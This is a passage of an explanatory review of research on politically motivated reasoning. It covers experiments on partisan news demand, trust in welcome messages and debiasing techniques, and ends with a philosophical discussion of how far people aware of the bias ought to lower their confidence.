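| Biden voters: share subscribing | −2.6 points | −8.6 points |
| Trump voters: expected accuracy | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Trump voters: share subscribing | +0.5 points | −5.2 points |

Demand for a newspaper fell clearly when its slant favoured the other party and hardly changed when it favoured the reader's own. If readers had wanted only accuracy, demand would have fallen in both cases, and if they had wanted only agreement, it would have risen when the slant favoured their own party.

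The Biden voters provide the better evidence that people value agreement. They thought the left-leaning newsletter was much less accurate than a balanced one, but they subscribed to it almost as often. If accuracy were all that mattered to them, and mattered as much as their response to the right-leaning newsletter implies, subscriptions should have fallen by about 7 points instead of 2.6. The Trump voters were just as willing to subscribe to the right-leaning newsletter as to the balanced one, but this is unsurprising because they thought it was hardly less accurate.

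Chopra and colleagues then estimated how much each motive counts. In their model, the appeal of the newsletter to a reader is

$$u = \bar{u} + 0.24\,s + 0.35\,b + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is how accurate she expects it to be, $b$ is how far she expects it to lean her way, $\bar{u}$ is its general appeal and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. Both expectations are in standard deviations. If the newsletter became one standard deviation less accurate and one standard deviation more agreeable, it would gain slightly in appeal. Accuracy gets about 41 percent of the total weight, but the estimates are too rough to rule out an even split.

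In an earlier experiment, *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) varied the accuracy of the news instead of its slant. They offered more than 8,000 people who had voted Democratic in 2020 a newsletter about President Biden's economic relief plan, and told some of them that the researchers would fact-check every story. When the stories came from a left-leaning source, fact-checking made people see the newsletter as more accurate but hardly changed overall demand. Moderate Democrats became more likely to subscribe, and strongly ideological ones less likely. When the stories came from a right-leaning source, fact-checking increased demand among all Democrats.

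This is hard to explain if strongly ideological readers wanted only accuracy, unless they distrusted the fact-checkers. They may have expected the checking to remove some of what they liked about the stories. Moderate readers behaved more as if they wanted the truth, so averaging all the readers together would hide two opposite reactions.

These results fit Peterson and Iyengar's finding that paying people for correct answers didn't change which articles they chose. Someone who thinks her own side's news is the most accurate will choose it whether she wants accurate news or news that favors her side.

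### Does anyone avoid news because they distrust their own judgement?

None of these researchers reports that people commonly gave "I wouldn't judge it fairly" as a reason. Frimer and colleagues asked people to rate a fixed set of expected consequences, such as anger or a fight, and Levy and colleagues offered a fixed list of nine reasons, but neither list included anything like it. Levy, Çıbık and Chopra also let people answer in their own words, so people could have said it there. In response to Levy's open question, 46 percent of Israelis said they preferred to read about their own group, and another 25 percent expressed a lack of interest in the other group or hatred of it.

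People's choices don't suggest that they distrust their own judgement either. A reader who did would be wary of weak articles on both sides. Çıbık's participants paid to swap a disagreeable article for an agreeable one, which would increase the risk for anyone worried about being too easily convinced by her own side.

Dana might have one sensible reason to avoid only the other side. If she knew that insults made her hold her views more stubbornly, as they did some of Kim's participants, she could refuse hostile articles and still read polite ones. Frimer's participants expected to feel angry, but the researchers didn't ask whether they thought anger would affect their judgement. People can avoid an argument because it would upset them, without having any opinion on how well they would assess it.

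The experiments separate the other explanations better. The *Boston Herald* study shows that perceived inaccuracy isn't the only reason people avoid opposing news, and the comparison of Israelis with Jordanians shows that the way the news is written isn't the only reason either. It is harder to tell whether people are knowingly protecting their beliefs.

Some people admitted to avoiding an article on purpose by ticking the reason on Levy's list that it is best for Israelis not to read certain things. But they may have been thinking of loyalty or wartime morale, and may have been confident that the article wouldn't change their own minds.

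Biden voters who subscribed to the left-leaning newsletter seem to have known that the source was slanted. When the researchers asked a separate group why the *Herald* had reported only one figure, 54 percent mentioned political bias without prompting. Yet subscribers to a slanted newsletter were less likely than subscribers to a balanced one to mention accuracy, and more likely to give a vague reason. Chopra and colleagues suggest that people prefer explanations that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. People who had just heard about one-sided reporting may also have seen no point in praising the newspaper's accuracy. Under either explanation, people who know that a newsletter is biased may not realize that they will believe it too readily.

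If some people avoid opposing news because they expect to handle it badly, Levy's experiment suggests they are too pessimistic, at least about stories of this kind. Because the prices were random, many Israelis read an article about a Palestinian man whose two grandchildren had died in an air strike, including people who had bid little for it. Most read it carefully enough to answer questions about it. Afterwards, 36 percent correctly agreed that Israeli strikes had killed thousands of children in Gaza, compared with 29 percent of those who read about Israeli victims. More of them also said they felt sorry for Gazan civilians and that Israel should take their suffering into account.

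These effects were generally no smaller among people who had been less willing to read about Palestinians. The article didn't change how many people rejected the false claim that most of those killed were militants, perhaps because it gave the number of children killed but not the number of civilians. A person who avoided such articles could protect her opinions from change, but she would also be slightly more likely to get a basic fact about the war wrong.

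## Do people guard against the bias, and can they be taught to?

Someone who expected her wishes to distort her judgement would do better to change how she reads than to avoid the other side's news. She could decide in advance what would change her mind, or read the arguments about a policy before finding out where her party stands. People may take these precautions out of habit, but otherwise they have little reason to unless they expect to be biased. Taking precautions is therefore better evidence of awareness of the bias than a low bid is.

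Most experiments assign participants a precaution instead of observing whether they take one on their own. These experiments can show that the precaution reduces the bias, but participants may follow it without noticing any bias in themselves. People can also learn to admit that they are biased and still reason as they did before.

### Allowing for bias in other people

People readily take other people's politically motivated reasoning into account when they have a financial incentive to do so. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, paired American social media users as senders and receivers of messages on topics such as crime by immigrants and unemployment under Trump. The receiver reported a prior belief about which of two answers was correct. The sender learned the correct answer and chose whether to send it or the false one, and the receiver rated how likely the message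 was to be true. Thaler paid a randomly chosen group of senders according to this rating, while the other senders' pay didn't depend on it.

Senders could choose a different message for each prior belief a receiver might hold. Among receivers with the same prior, paid senders sent more falsehoods when these suited the receiver's party. If these senders had thought receivers judged messages only by plausibility, a receiver's party should have made no difference. Unpaid senders didn't favor falsehoods that suited the receiver's party, so kindness to receivers can't explain the pattern.

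Paid senders might instead have thought that receivers expect strangers to slant messages against the receivers' party, and so find a message that favors it more believable. Thaler ruled this out in a second experiment by having receivers rate messages from a computer, as in his main design, so their opinion of senders could not matter. The sender saw the receiver's median guess and picked the "greater than" or the "less than" message, and paid senders earned more if the receiver had trusted that message.

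| Extra false messages, in percentage points (standard error) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Paid senders, when the falsehood suited the receiver's party instead of the truth | 7.1 (3.2) | 14.5 (4.5) |
| Paid senders compared with unpaid senders, overall | 7.3 (2.5) | 8.5 (2.3) |

In both experiments, paying people for seeming truthful made false messages about a third more common. The first result in the table is only a little more than twice its standard error, so the second experiment gives firmer evidence.

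Most senders in the second experiment would also pay to learn a receiver's party when the question was political, but most would not when it was neutral. They used what they learned to send more falsehoods. On average, they overestimated how much party affects a receiver's judgement. People in Thaler's main experiment, by contrast, bid about as much for a political message as for a neutral one.

Receivers didn't allow for any of this. They rated paid and unpaid senders as equally truthful, and when Thaler asked them to predict how senders would behave, they didn't expect payment to make a difference.

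Suppose that Dana, the Democratic voter, thinks a claim that suits her party is as likely to be true as false. Suppose too that paid senders lie to her 25 percent of the time when the truth suits her and 40 percent of the time when it doesn't, roughly the gap in the second experiment. She will receive a true welcome message with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and a false one with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so a welcome message is 65 percent likely to be true. The same calculation gives 71 percent for an unwelcome message. If she knew that senders were exploiting her bias, she would trust unwelcome messages more than welcome ones, because a sender who wants her approval has little reason to invent unwelcome ones.

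Thaler interprets the receivers' behaviour as a sign of a bias blind spot, since they act as if other people thought them less biased than they are. But the receivers may just not have thought about what senders stood to gain. Someone can know her own weaknesses and still not work out how a stranger would exploit them.

People seem to have a fairly accurate picture of where wishes distort judgement, at least in others. For his study of good news, Thaler ran a survey in which people predicted how others would judge various messages. Clear majorities expected others to lean toward news that favoured their party or their own performance. On topics such as cancer survival, about as many expected a lean toward bad news as toward good. These predictions were close to his experimental results.

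### Choosing what to know first

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia gave people a chance to protect their own judgement. Participants advised a client on which product to choose and could earn a commission for recommending a particular one. They could choose whether to learn about the commission before or after examining the product. An adviser who learns about it first can persuade herself that the product is good. Examining the product first lets her form an opinion before she knows what she stands to gain.

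Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30 percent preferred the order that made it harder to distort their beliefs, while more than 40 percent preferred the order that made it easier, even when it cost them something. Other people could predict how the order would affect recommendations.

The 30 percent are the best evidence that some people foresee their bias and guard against it, though some may just have thought it natural to look at the product first. The larger group is harder to interpret. Some advisers may have been curious about the commission. Others may have understood how it would affect their judgement and welcomed the effect, much as Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants approved of their own moral bias.

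Saccardo and Serra-Garcia didn't always give people the order they had chosen, so they could compare people who got their preference with people who didn't. The protective order reduced self-serving advice only among people who had chosen that order. A precaution may therefore do little to reduce bias in people who aren't trying to be fair.

The experiment was not political, and a commission is easier to guard against than party loyalty. The adviser knows that the commission exists, how much it is worth and which product it favours. A voter reading about crime has no such clear information about her own wishes, so the share of people who would guard against their own political bias may well be smaller than 30 percent. The figure does show that a substantial minority of a group can be aware of their bias even when the group's average behaviour looks unaware.

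### Practice and feedback

Participants in Thaler's main experiment didn't learn about their bias by repeating the same kind of judgement. They trusted pro-party messages more than anti-party messages in every round. The gap was 7.7 points in the first six rounds and 9.0 in the next six, an increase small enough to be chance.

Two other features of the experiment might have reduced the bias but didn't. Thaler told some participants that the true and false sources were equally likely, which is most of what a person needs to work out that the messages are uninformative. The gap was 8.8 points both for them and for the rest. Some participants had to guess the answer again after reading the message, which might have reminded them that they had just called both directions equally likely. Their gap was 9.2 points, against 8.5 for those who bid for a message instead.

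These results don't show that people can't learn, because the participants had no way to find out that they had been wrong. In 2019 Thaler registered an experiment, *Debiasing Motivated Reasoning Through Learning*, that would tell people when they were wrong. He planned a control group of 350 people and a feedback group of 700, who would receive feedback from the fourth round on. Whenever someone in the feedback group scored worse on a trust rating than they would have with the safe answer of 5/10, an extra page would tell them which source had sent the message, then ask whether they thought motivated reasoning had played a part in their error.

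This would have been an unusually direct test of whether people notice the bias in themselves and whether they improve. However, the registry lists no result, and Thaler leaves the feedback rounds out of his main analysis in the papers that use this sample. The 2019 replication of his original finding used the untreated participants.

The feedback is also imperfect. Under Thaler's scoring rule, a rating scores below the safe answer only if it leans toward the wrong source. If Dana rates a welcome message 7/10 and it is true, she scores well and doesn't see the page, although she leaned the way she always does. Someone with no political feelings who guesses at random will see the page often. A participant could also respond by answering 5/10 every time, which would reduce her measured bias to zero without her noticing anything about her politics.

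A second registered experiment, *Debiasing Motivated Reasoning* (Ngangoue, Sticher and Thaler, 2023), would separate those two lessons. The researchers planned to tell 600 people what their inaccurate ratings had cost them, have another 600 consider whether motivated reasoning had affected their ratings, and give a further 600 no feedback. If learning the cost worked as well as introspection, people could improve without understanding why they had erred. The registry lists no result for this experiment either.

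The effect of feedback may also fade. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), the economist Florian Zimmermann reports that good news about oneself has a lasting effect on beliefs, while the effect of bad news fades, partly because people recall it less well. People told that their politics biased their answers may therefore forget it sooner than they would a compliment on their fairness. Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced motivated reasoning. But payment alone doesn't eliminate the bias, since Thaler paid for accuracy and still found it.

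### Telling people to be fair, and telling them how

The simplest advice is to be objective. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the same kind of death penalty studies as Lord's earlier experiment. They asked one group of students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and another to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

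Asking students to be objective made no difference. Students who considered the opposite result no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views no longer moved apart. A likely reason is that people who already feel objective don't know what to change when asked to be fair. Considering the opposite result gave students the specific task of looking for faults in a study they liked, as they would have if it had come out the other way.

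The instruction made people less biased by the experiment's own measure, but it didn't depend on their noticing the bias. A student could follow it as a routine while thinking she had never needed it.

The instruction may also remove more than bias. If a student with good grounds for her view rates the two studies exactly alike, she may be ignoring something she knows. The experiment can't show how much of the difference in ratings that the instruction removed was reasonable. This matters less when people have little solid knowledge of the subject, as was probably true of most undergraduates reading about deterrence.

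In the last part of their 2007 work on the introspection illusion, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler had some students read about how often unconscious processes shape judgement, and so why looking inward is a poor way to check for bias. Those students stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. The earlier warning to Stanford students had mostly failed, perhaps because those students were told only that most people overrate themselves. A student can accept that and still look inward, find no bias, and conclude that she is an exception.

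The students admitted to being as biased as other people, but that isn't evidence that they became less biased or could tell which of their judgements to distrust. Someone can believe they are as biased as the average person and still defend every particular judgement they make. Admitting bias might still help indirectly, by making people more willing to take advice or to use a technique such as considering the opposite.

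*Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* came closer to connecting awareness with improvement. Researchers asked 1,026 Americans for their party, showed a randomly chosen group that they were biased, and then gave everyone true and false political news. People often "remember" events from invented stories, especially stories that suit their side, but those who had been shown their own bias reported fewer such memories. This suggests that showing people their bias can do more than change what they say about it. However, false memory is a different error from misjudging evidence, and the demonstration might also have made people warier of news in general.

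Ordinary teaching can reduce some biases. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 397 students in critical thinking classes and other philosophy classes. The critical thinking classes greatly reduced four common errors, including inferring causes from correlations and continuing to spend on something because of money already spent, and the improvement lasted at least 16 months. A student can avoid those errors by learning and applying a rule, and she usually has no stake in a particular answer. Politically motivated reasoning has no such rule, and people often want a particular answer to be true. For example, a student who knows that correlation doesn't prove causation may remember it mainly when she dislikes the correlation.

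### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

A person can limit the influence of a wish by deciding what a fact would mean before she learns it. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tested this on 2,000 Americans. Their nine issues included climate change, racial bias in policing and taxes on the richest 1 percent. Participants first guessed a relevant figure, such as how many of the last 20 years were among the hottest on record. The researchers then divided them at random, separately for each issue:

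- A control group gave their opinions on a related question, such as whether the government should take strong action on the climate.
- An information group learned the true figure, which was 19, and then gave their opinions.
- A hypothetical group said what their opinions would be if they learned that the figure was 19. They also answered for two other possible figures, without learning which was true.

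The hypothetical group claimed to be open-minded, and the opinions they imagined holding differed clearly from the control group's actual opinions. The information group knew the fact was true, but the researchers couldn't distinguish their opinions from the control group's. People resisted a fact most when it was unwelcome to their side. Some of the facts were awkward for Republicans, who greatly underestimated the number of hot years, and others for Democrats, who greatly overestimated the share of people killed by police who were black (26.4 percent).

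This tests self-knowledge better than a rating scale does, because it compares what people expect of themselves with what similar people do. If participants had known how they would treat unwelcome facts, the hypothetical group would have reported almost no change.

The comparison may exaggerate their mistake, though. People who are asked the same question three times, with a different figure supplied each time, can easily conclude that the researcher expects their answers to vary. They may also have answered a slightly different question, about how far such a fact ought to move them. And people who are told a surprising figure may not quite believe it, whereas those answering a hypothetical question are asked to take it as given. This last problem would be worst for unwelcome facts, which are usually furthest from what people already think.

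The commitment itself had a narrow effect. At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their actual opinions on two closely related questions, only one of which they had answered in advance. On policing, for example, one question was whether the police are systemically racist and the other was whether to move some of their funding to social services. The bias was much smaller on the question they had answered in advance but undiminished on the other. A week later, the bias on the question they had answered in advance had grown back substantially, though it was still weaker there.

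Stating an opinion in advance made people less biased, but there is little sign that it made them notice their bias. If they had realised they were resisting an unwelcome fact, they should have been more careful with the next question about the same fact. Instead, they seemed only to stick to the opinions they had already stated. Anyone using this precaution on themselves would have to write down an answer to each question the fact might affect, and look at it again later.

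### Hearing the arguments before the party's position

Another precaution is to form an opinion before politics comes into it. Kashner and Stalinski (2024), in *Preempting polarization*, tried this with 851 Republicans on net neutrality, an issue that few Americans had thought about. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, without blocking some websites or speeding up others. Democrats generally support net neutrality rules and Republicans oppose them.

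Kashner and Stalinski showed every participant the same material and varied only the order. One part explained where the parties stood on net neutrality rules. The other consisted of videos with factual arguments for and against the rules, after which participants wrote at least 20 words on which argument had convinced them. After both parts, participants divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. Republicans who had heard the arguments first gave 21.6 percent of the bonus, compared with 14.7 percent for those who had heard the parties' positions first.

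The difference was about three and a half cents a person, but it lasted. The typical participant took a follow-up 30 days later that hid its connection to the first study. The people who had heard the arguments first still supported net neutrality more, while views on two unrelated issues didn't differ.

The parties' positions also affected which arguments people found convincing. Republicans who didn't yet know their party's position were 16 percentage points more likely to choose an argument for net neutrality than those who did. Some of that gap could be reasonable, since a party's position gives some evidence to a voter who trusts the party.

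By Bayes' rule, the order shouldn't matter once people have seen everything, so the gap in donations means that at least one group made an error, though it doesn't show which. Republicans who knew their party's position may have watched the videos looking for reasons to agree with it, or those who watched the videos first may have stuck to what they had written and given too little weight to their party's view. Kashner and Stalinski accept that the method may work partly through people's wish to be consistent with themselves, which would mean that it partly replaces loyalty to a party with loyalty to one's own first opinion.

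The writing task may also explain why the result differs from that of Little and Nunnari, who found that hearing a party's endorsement first made no detectable difference. Their participants read a short argument and didn't have to take a side in their own words before learning where the parties stood.

The same experiment with 841 Democrats found no clear effect. Those who heard the arguments first gave 1.5 points more, which could easily be chance. But knowing their party's position made Democrats 7.6 points more likely to argue for net neutrality, so party affected their reading of the arguments too. Kashner and Stalinski suggest that many Democrats already favoured the policy, or saw less need to donate once they knew their party was fighting for it.

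The reduction among Republicans is evidence about the bias but not about awareness of it, because participants didn't choose the order and had no reason to see it as a safeguard. A voter could use the method by reading about a ballot measure before looking up who supports it, but she would have to suspect that the endorsement would sway her. Kashner and Stalinski could find out how many people suspect this by letting participants choose the order, as Saccardo and Serra-Garcia did with their advisers.

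## What should people conclude on learning that they are prone to the bias?

Someone who learns about politically motivated reasoning might first ask whether it is a fault, since it may do them more good than harm.

### Can it be rational to be biased?

The economist Bryan Caplan, who objected that nobody pays voters to be right, thinks a voter's bias can be rational. He distinguishes epistemic rationality, forming beliefs in ways that tend to lead to the truth, from instrumental rationality, choosing effective ways to get what one wants. People can sometimes get more of what they want by caring less about the truth, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. It happens when people find some beliefs more appealing than others and their mistakes do them little harm.

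Politics meets both conditions. Suppose a false belief about crime leads Rick, the Republican voter, to support a policy that would cost him $1,000, and his vote has one chance in ten million of deciding whether it passes. On average his mistake costs him a hundredth of a cent, so even a slight pleasure in the belief outweighs it. Caplan thinks Rick relaxes his standards because he has no reason to keep them high, not that he chooses to believe something he knows is false.

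Thaler's participants were in a similar position even though he paid them for accuracy, because an average lean toward their party cost them almost nothing. Caplan would expect people to lean when it costs so little. But people unaware of their bias would have leaned too, so the result doesn't show that participants leaned because of the low cost.

In Kahan's version of the argument, the benefit is the approval of friends. A voter could win the same approval by pretending to agree, so the argument works only if sincere belief is easier to live with than pretence, which it may well be. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip imagines a billionaire who thinks that income tax is theft. The billionaire could campaign against the tax while privately thinking it fair, but he is much more comfortable believing that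 it is unjust.

These arguments show at most that the bias benefits the person who has it. If the policy Rick supports would also cost 300 million other people $1,000 each, his one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the vote means that his vote costs them an expected $30,000 in total. Caplan himself compares the result to the overuse of common land, where each person acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off.

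A belief can also benefit its holder without being supported by evidence. If Rick's friends would think less of him for doubting that murder rose, he has a reason to want to believe it, but that reason is not evidence that it did. In *Skepticism Motivated*, the philosophers Carter and McKenna (2020) apply this point to trust. (This is Robin McKenna, not the psychologist who ran the ballot experiment.) They accept deferring to people who are likely to know the answer, but argue that sharing someone's values is no reason to trust them about the climate.

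Carter and McKenna illustrate the danger with a survey that Kahan ran with two colleagues. On the left, 68 percent knew that most scientists think humans are causing global warming, compared with 12 percent on the right. But only 20 percent on the left thought most scientists agree that there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, compared with 37 percent on the right. America's National Academy of Sciences has reported that scientists do agree on this. People who trusted their own side would have been right about one topic and wrong about the other.

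Not everyone wants their beliefs to depend only on evidence. In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo report that some people's own standards for belief permit biased thinking. Someone with such standards might learn that she is biased and decide to stay that way. She would still need accurate estimates for decisions that depend on the facts, such as whether a neighbourhood is safe enough to move to.

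### The argument for being less confident

For people who do want their beliefs to be accurate, the argument runs as follows:

1. People like me bend the evidence on political questions toward the answer that suits our side.
2. I can't tell from the inside when I am doing it.
3. So I should be less confident in my answers to those questions than the evidence, as it looks to me, would suggest.

Worsnip supports the claim about bending evidence partly with the Stanford death penalty study and Kahan's work. Those experiments don't establish it, since different prior beliefs could explain their results. Thaler's experiment is better evidence, but it supports a more modest claim, that the average lean is 9 points or less.

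Worsnip also argues from coincidence. He imagines a conservative judge who says she sets her politics aside and reads only the plain meaning of the law, yet always reaches conservative rulings. Unbiased reading could produce that pattern, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and more so with every ruling. The argument is weaker for ordinary voters, who may have chosen their party because of what they believed. If someone became a Republican because she thought crime was out of control, it is no coincidence that a report of rising murders suits her politics.

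The claim that people can't detect the bias from the inside has stronger support. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, compares a biased thinker to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the pilot noticing. In one early experiment, two scientists sat in a chamber while a pump thinned the air. Colleagues saw that they were blue and could hardly stand, and let the air back in. One of the subjects wrote an indignant note: "some bastard has turned tap". A pilot who knows about this effect should distrust her fuel calculations until an oxygen meter shows that she is all right. Rechecking the arithmetic doesn't help, because a lack of oxygen would impair the recheck too.

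In the same way, someone who looks for bias in herself and finds none has learned very little. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias* that introspection is itself a biased test. Jyoti Kishore explains in a 2024 review of the book that this is because introspection misses real bias more often than it raises false alarms. Suppose Dana, the Democratic voter, thinks there is an even chance that her politics affected a judgement, and that introspection would catch one such case in ten. If she looks and finds nothing, the chance falls only from 50 to 47 percent.

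### Is evidence about the thinker evidence about murder?

Some philosophers accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. They say Dana's confidence about murder should depend on the evidence about murder, and a psychology experiment provides none. Eyal Tal, whose argument Worsnip discusses, puts this as a dilemma. If Dana's belief already fits the evidence, a warning that she is biased will mislead her. If it doesn't, she should have given it up anyway, so the warning adds nothing. She can know that one of these is true without knowing which, so Tal concludes she should ignore the warning.

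Worsnip replies that the warning is redundant only for someone who can see what the evidence supports. If Dana has misjudged the evidence, the warning may be the only thing that makes her suspect it. He also argues that if people tried to follow the rule "keep your belief if the evidence supports it", nearly everyone would keep their beliefs, because biased people think the evidence supports their beliefs too. Critics could answer that a rule can be correct even if people apply it badly. Worsnip's full reply depends on the disputed view that rules for belief are right partly because they serve our purposes.

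Roger White, another critic, proposes that people who learn they are prone to the bias should re-examine the evidence instead of directly lowering their confidence. Worsnip objects that the wishes that biased their first look would also bias the second. That is probably true if they re-examine the evidence without guidance, but White's advice may still work if they also consider the opposite result, which reduced the bias in the death penalty experiments.

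There is also disagreement about what a warning undermines. According to Worsnip, Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures argued in 2015 that learning that a desire influenced a belief can weaken a person's justification for it. They conceded that this affects only her justification for believing as she does, not how well the evidence supports the claim. Dana might have excellent statistics on murder and still be wrong to feel sure, if she would have accepted bad statistics just as readily.

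The distinction matters because wishes can also lead people to good evidence. Josh May writes in *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner* that he scrutinised research on disgust partly because he wanted to prove his opponents wrong. If he found a real flaw in a study, others can check it regardless of his motive. He has more reason to doubt his overall impression of the field, since he may have been less critical of studies he liked.

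### How much less confident?

Philosophers who accept the argument rarely put a number on the discount, but Thaler's results allow an estimate. If someone accepts that her wishes shift her odds that a report is true by 1.2, the average factor he found, she should divide those odds by 1.2 when the report is welcome and multiply them by 1.2 when it is unwelcome.

Suppose Dana starts with no idea whether murder fell under Obama, reads a report that it did, and becomes 75 percent sure. Her odds are 3 to 1. Dividing them by 1.2 gives 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent. The table shows the same correction for other levels of confidence.

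| Dana's confidence in a welcome claim after one report | After correcting for an average bias |
|---|---|
| 54.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 98.8% |

The correction removes everything she thought she had learned from an empty message but hardly changes a conclusion that rests on strong evidence.

The table covers a single report. If Dana is 90 percent sure because she has read ten reports, the right discount depends on how the bias accumulates. If it affects her overall view once, as in Bronnikov's model, she should still drop to 88 percent. If it affects each report separately, as Thaler's equation implies, she should divide her odds by 1.2 ten times, which leaves her 59 percent sure. No experiment in this literature shows which is closer to the truth for news that people read over years, so the right discount on a settled political opinion could be trivial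 or very large.

Dana also can't learn much about her own bias from an average. The average gap of 9 points could mean that everyone has a 9-point gap, or that one person in five has a 45-point gap and the rest have none. In the second case, four people in five should stay at 75 percent after reading the report, and the fifth should drop to 53. Correcting to 71 percent would be too much for most people and far too little for the rest, but 71 is still a sensible estimate for someone who has no idea which group she is in.

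If Dana is a strong partisan, she could start with a larger discount, since the gap was wider for strong partisans. Measuring her own bias would be harder. If the 18-point spread in individual gaps was all chance, she would need to answer more than 300 political questions, about 36 times as many as Thaler asked, to measure her own gap to within about 3 points.

Ballantyne makes a related point about the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he had more self-knowledge than many academics he knew and could therefore partly discount their disagreement. Research on the bias blind spot shows that people generally make such claims whether or not they are true. Fumerton therefore needs evidence besides his own impression, although the research doesn't show that he was wrong about himself.

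### Does the argument lead to doubting everything?

If people should distrust every belief that a wish might have shaped, they may have to distrust nearly all their beliefs, including their belief in the research on bias. In *The bias paradox*, Mugg and Khalidi ask how people could tell that they were irrational, since they would have to use their own reasoning to find out.

Carter and McKenna take this worry furthest. They imagine Tim, who believes that humans are warming the planet and has good evidence for it, but accepted that evidence only because people around him approve of it. They argue that his belief is true but unjustified. They compare him to a woman who trusts only French mapmakers, so she rejects evidence from an Italian and then accepts the same evidence from a Frenchman. They also imagine Diane, who accepted the climate evidence because it was good. When she reads the research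 on motivated reasoning, she realises that she can't rule out having reasoned like Tim. On some theories of knowledge, she therefore no longer knows that humans are warming the planet.

Kelly disagrees about people like Tim. In *Bias, Knowledge, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (2024), he argues that biased people can sometimes know things, even if their bias guarantees they would have believed the same thing had it been false. One of his examples, described in a review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is a person born with the belief that pit bulls are dangerous. If evolution produced the belief because it was true, it is no accident that the person is right. Party loyalty doesn't seem to work this way, since it led people on the left to the right answer about climate scientists and the wrong one about nuclear waste.

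Diane's case is less alarming if we ask how confident she should be rather than whether she "knows". Suppose she is 99 percent sure that humans are the main cause of warming. If she thinks she may have an average bias, she should lower that to about 98.8 percent. She can't rule out the bias, but the evidence is strong enough that she doesn't need to.

Most beliefs don't need even that correction. Thaler found no general lean toward good news on topics such as cancer survival, so the claim that people like Dana bend the evidence doesn't extend to everything they would like to be true. The evidence for the bias also doesn't rely on anyone's introspection. Even if a Republican and a Democrat both have the bias, they can check that the two messages in Thaler's experiment are equally likely to be true, then compare the ratings.

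### Should people move toward their opponents?

The fact that a person is biased doesn't imply that the truth lies somewhere between her view and her opponents'. Suppose Dana is 95 percent sure that humans are the main cause of climate change and Rick is 40 percent sure. Correcting for an average bias would lower Dana's confidence to 94 percent. Splitting the difference with Rick would lower it to about 68 percent, taking her further from the truth for no good reason. The experiments suggest how much people overweight welcome evidence, not whether Rick is right.

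Rick's disagreement may still be a separate reason for doubt, if he is about as well informed as Dana. People usually avoid the doubt by deciding that the other person is biased, and Ballantyne examines several ways to justify that. Dana might argue that Rick must be biased because she is right, but anyone could use that argument to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them. She might say that she has checked herself and is neutral, but the blind spot makes that check unreliable.

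Dana might instead point to something known to distort Rick's judgement. If a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played best, and he turns out to be Aksel's father, other listeners can discount his opinion, but only if they don't have children competing too. Likewise, Dana can't dismiss Rick's opinion because he is a loyal partisan if she is one too.

Ballantyne does allow people to dismiss an opponent who has seen overwhelming evidence and still rejects it, as members of the Flat Earth Society do. He says the same of scientists who deny climate change while taking money from the oil industry. So Dana can stay confident about climate change because of the evidence. But she should take Rick's view more seriously on whether murder rose or fell by a few percent, at least until one of them looks up the figures.

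Biased people think their evidence is overwhelming too. Kelly argues that an unbiased person is usually better placed to hold firm than a biased one. He also suspects that "the rich get richer", because people with accurate views are better at judging other people and sources, which makes their views still more accurate. The *Notre Dame* reviewer objects that being reliable doesn't make someone reasonable. A blindfolded man with a perfect inner compass would point north every time, but if he had no reason to trust the compass, he would be no more rational than a lucky guesser. Even if Kelly is right, his answer doesn't help Dana decide what to do, because she would think her views were accurate whether or not they were.

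Trying to be fair in a general way can also lead people to overcorrect, as some of Prior's respondents apparently did. Ballantyne reports that psychologists are pessimistic about people's ability to correct their own biases, because doing so requires knowing which bias is at work, how strong it is and in which direction it pushes. He suggests borrowing a practice from institutions, where journal editors and college deans step aside from decisions in which they have a stake.

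A voter can't set aside her own opinions, but she can let someone else settle a factual question. Dana and Rick could agree on a source for the murder rate before either sees the figure. They would then learn that the rate had hardly changed, without either having to work out how biased they had been.
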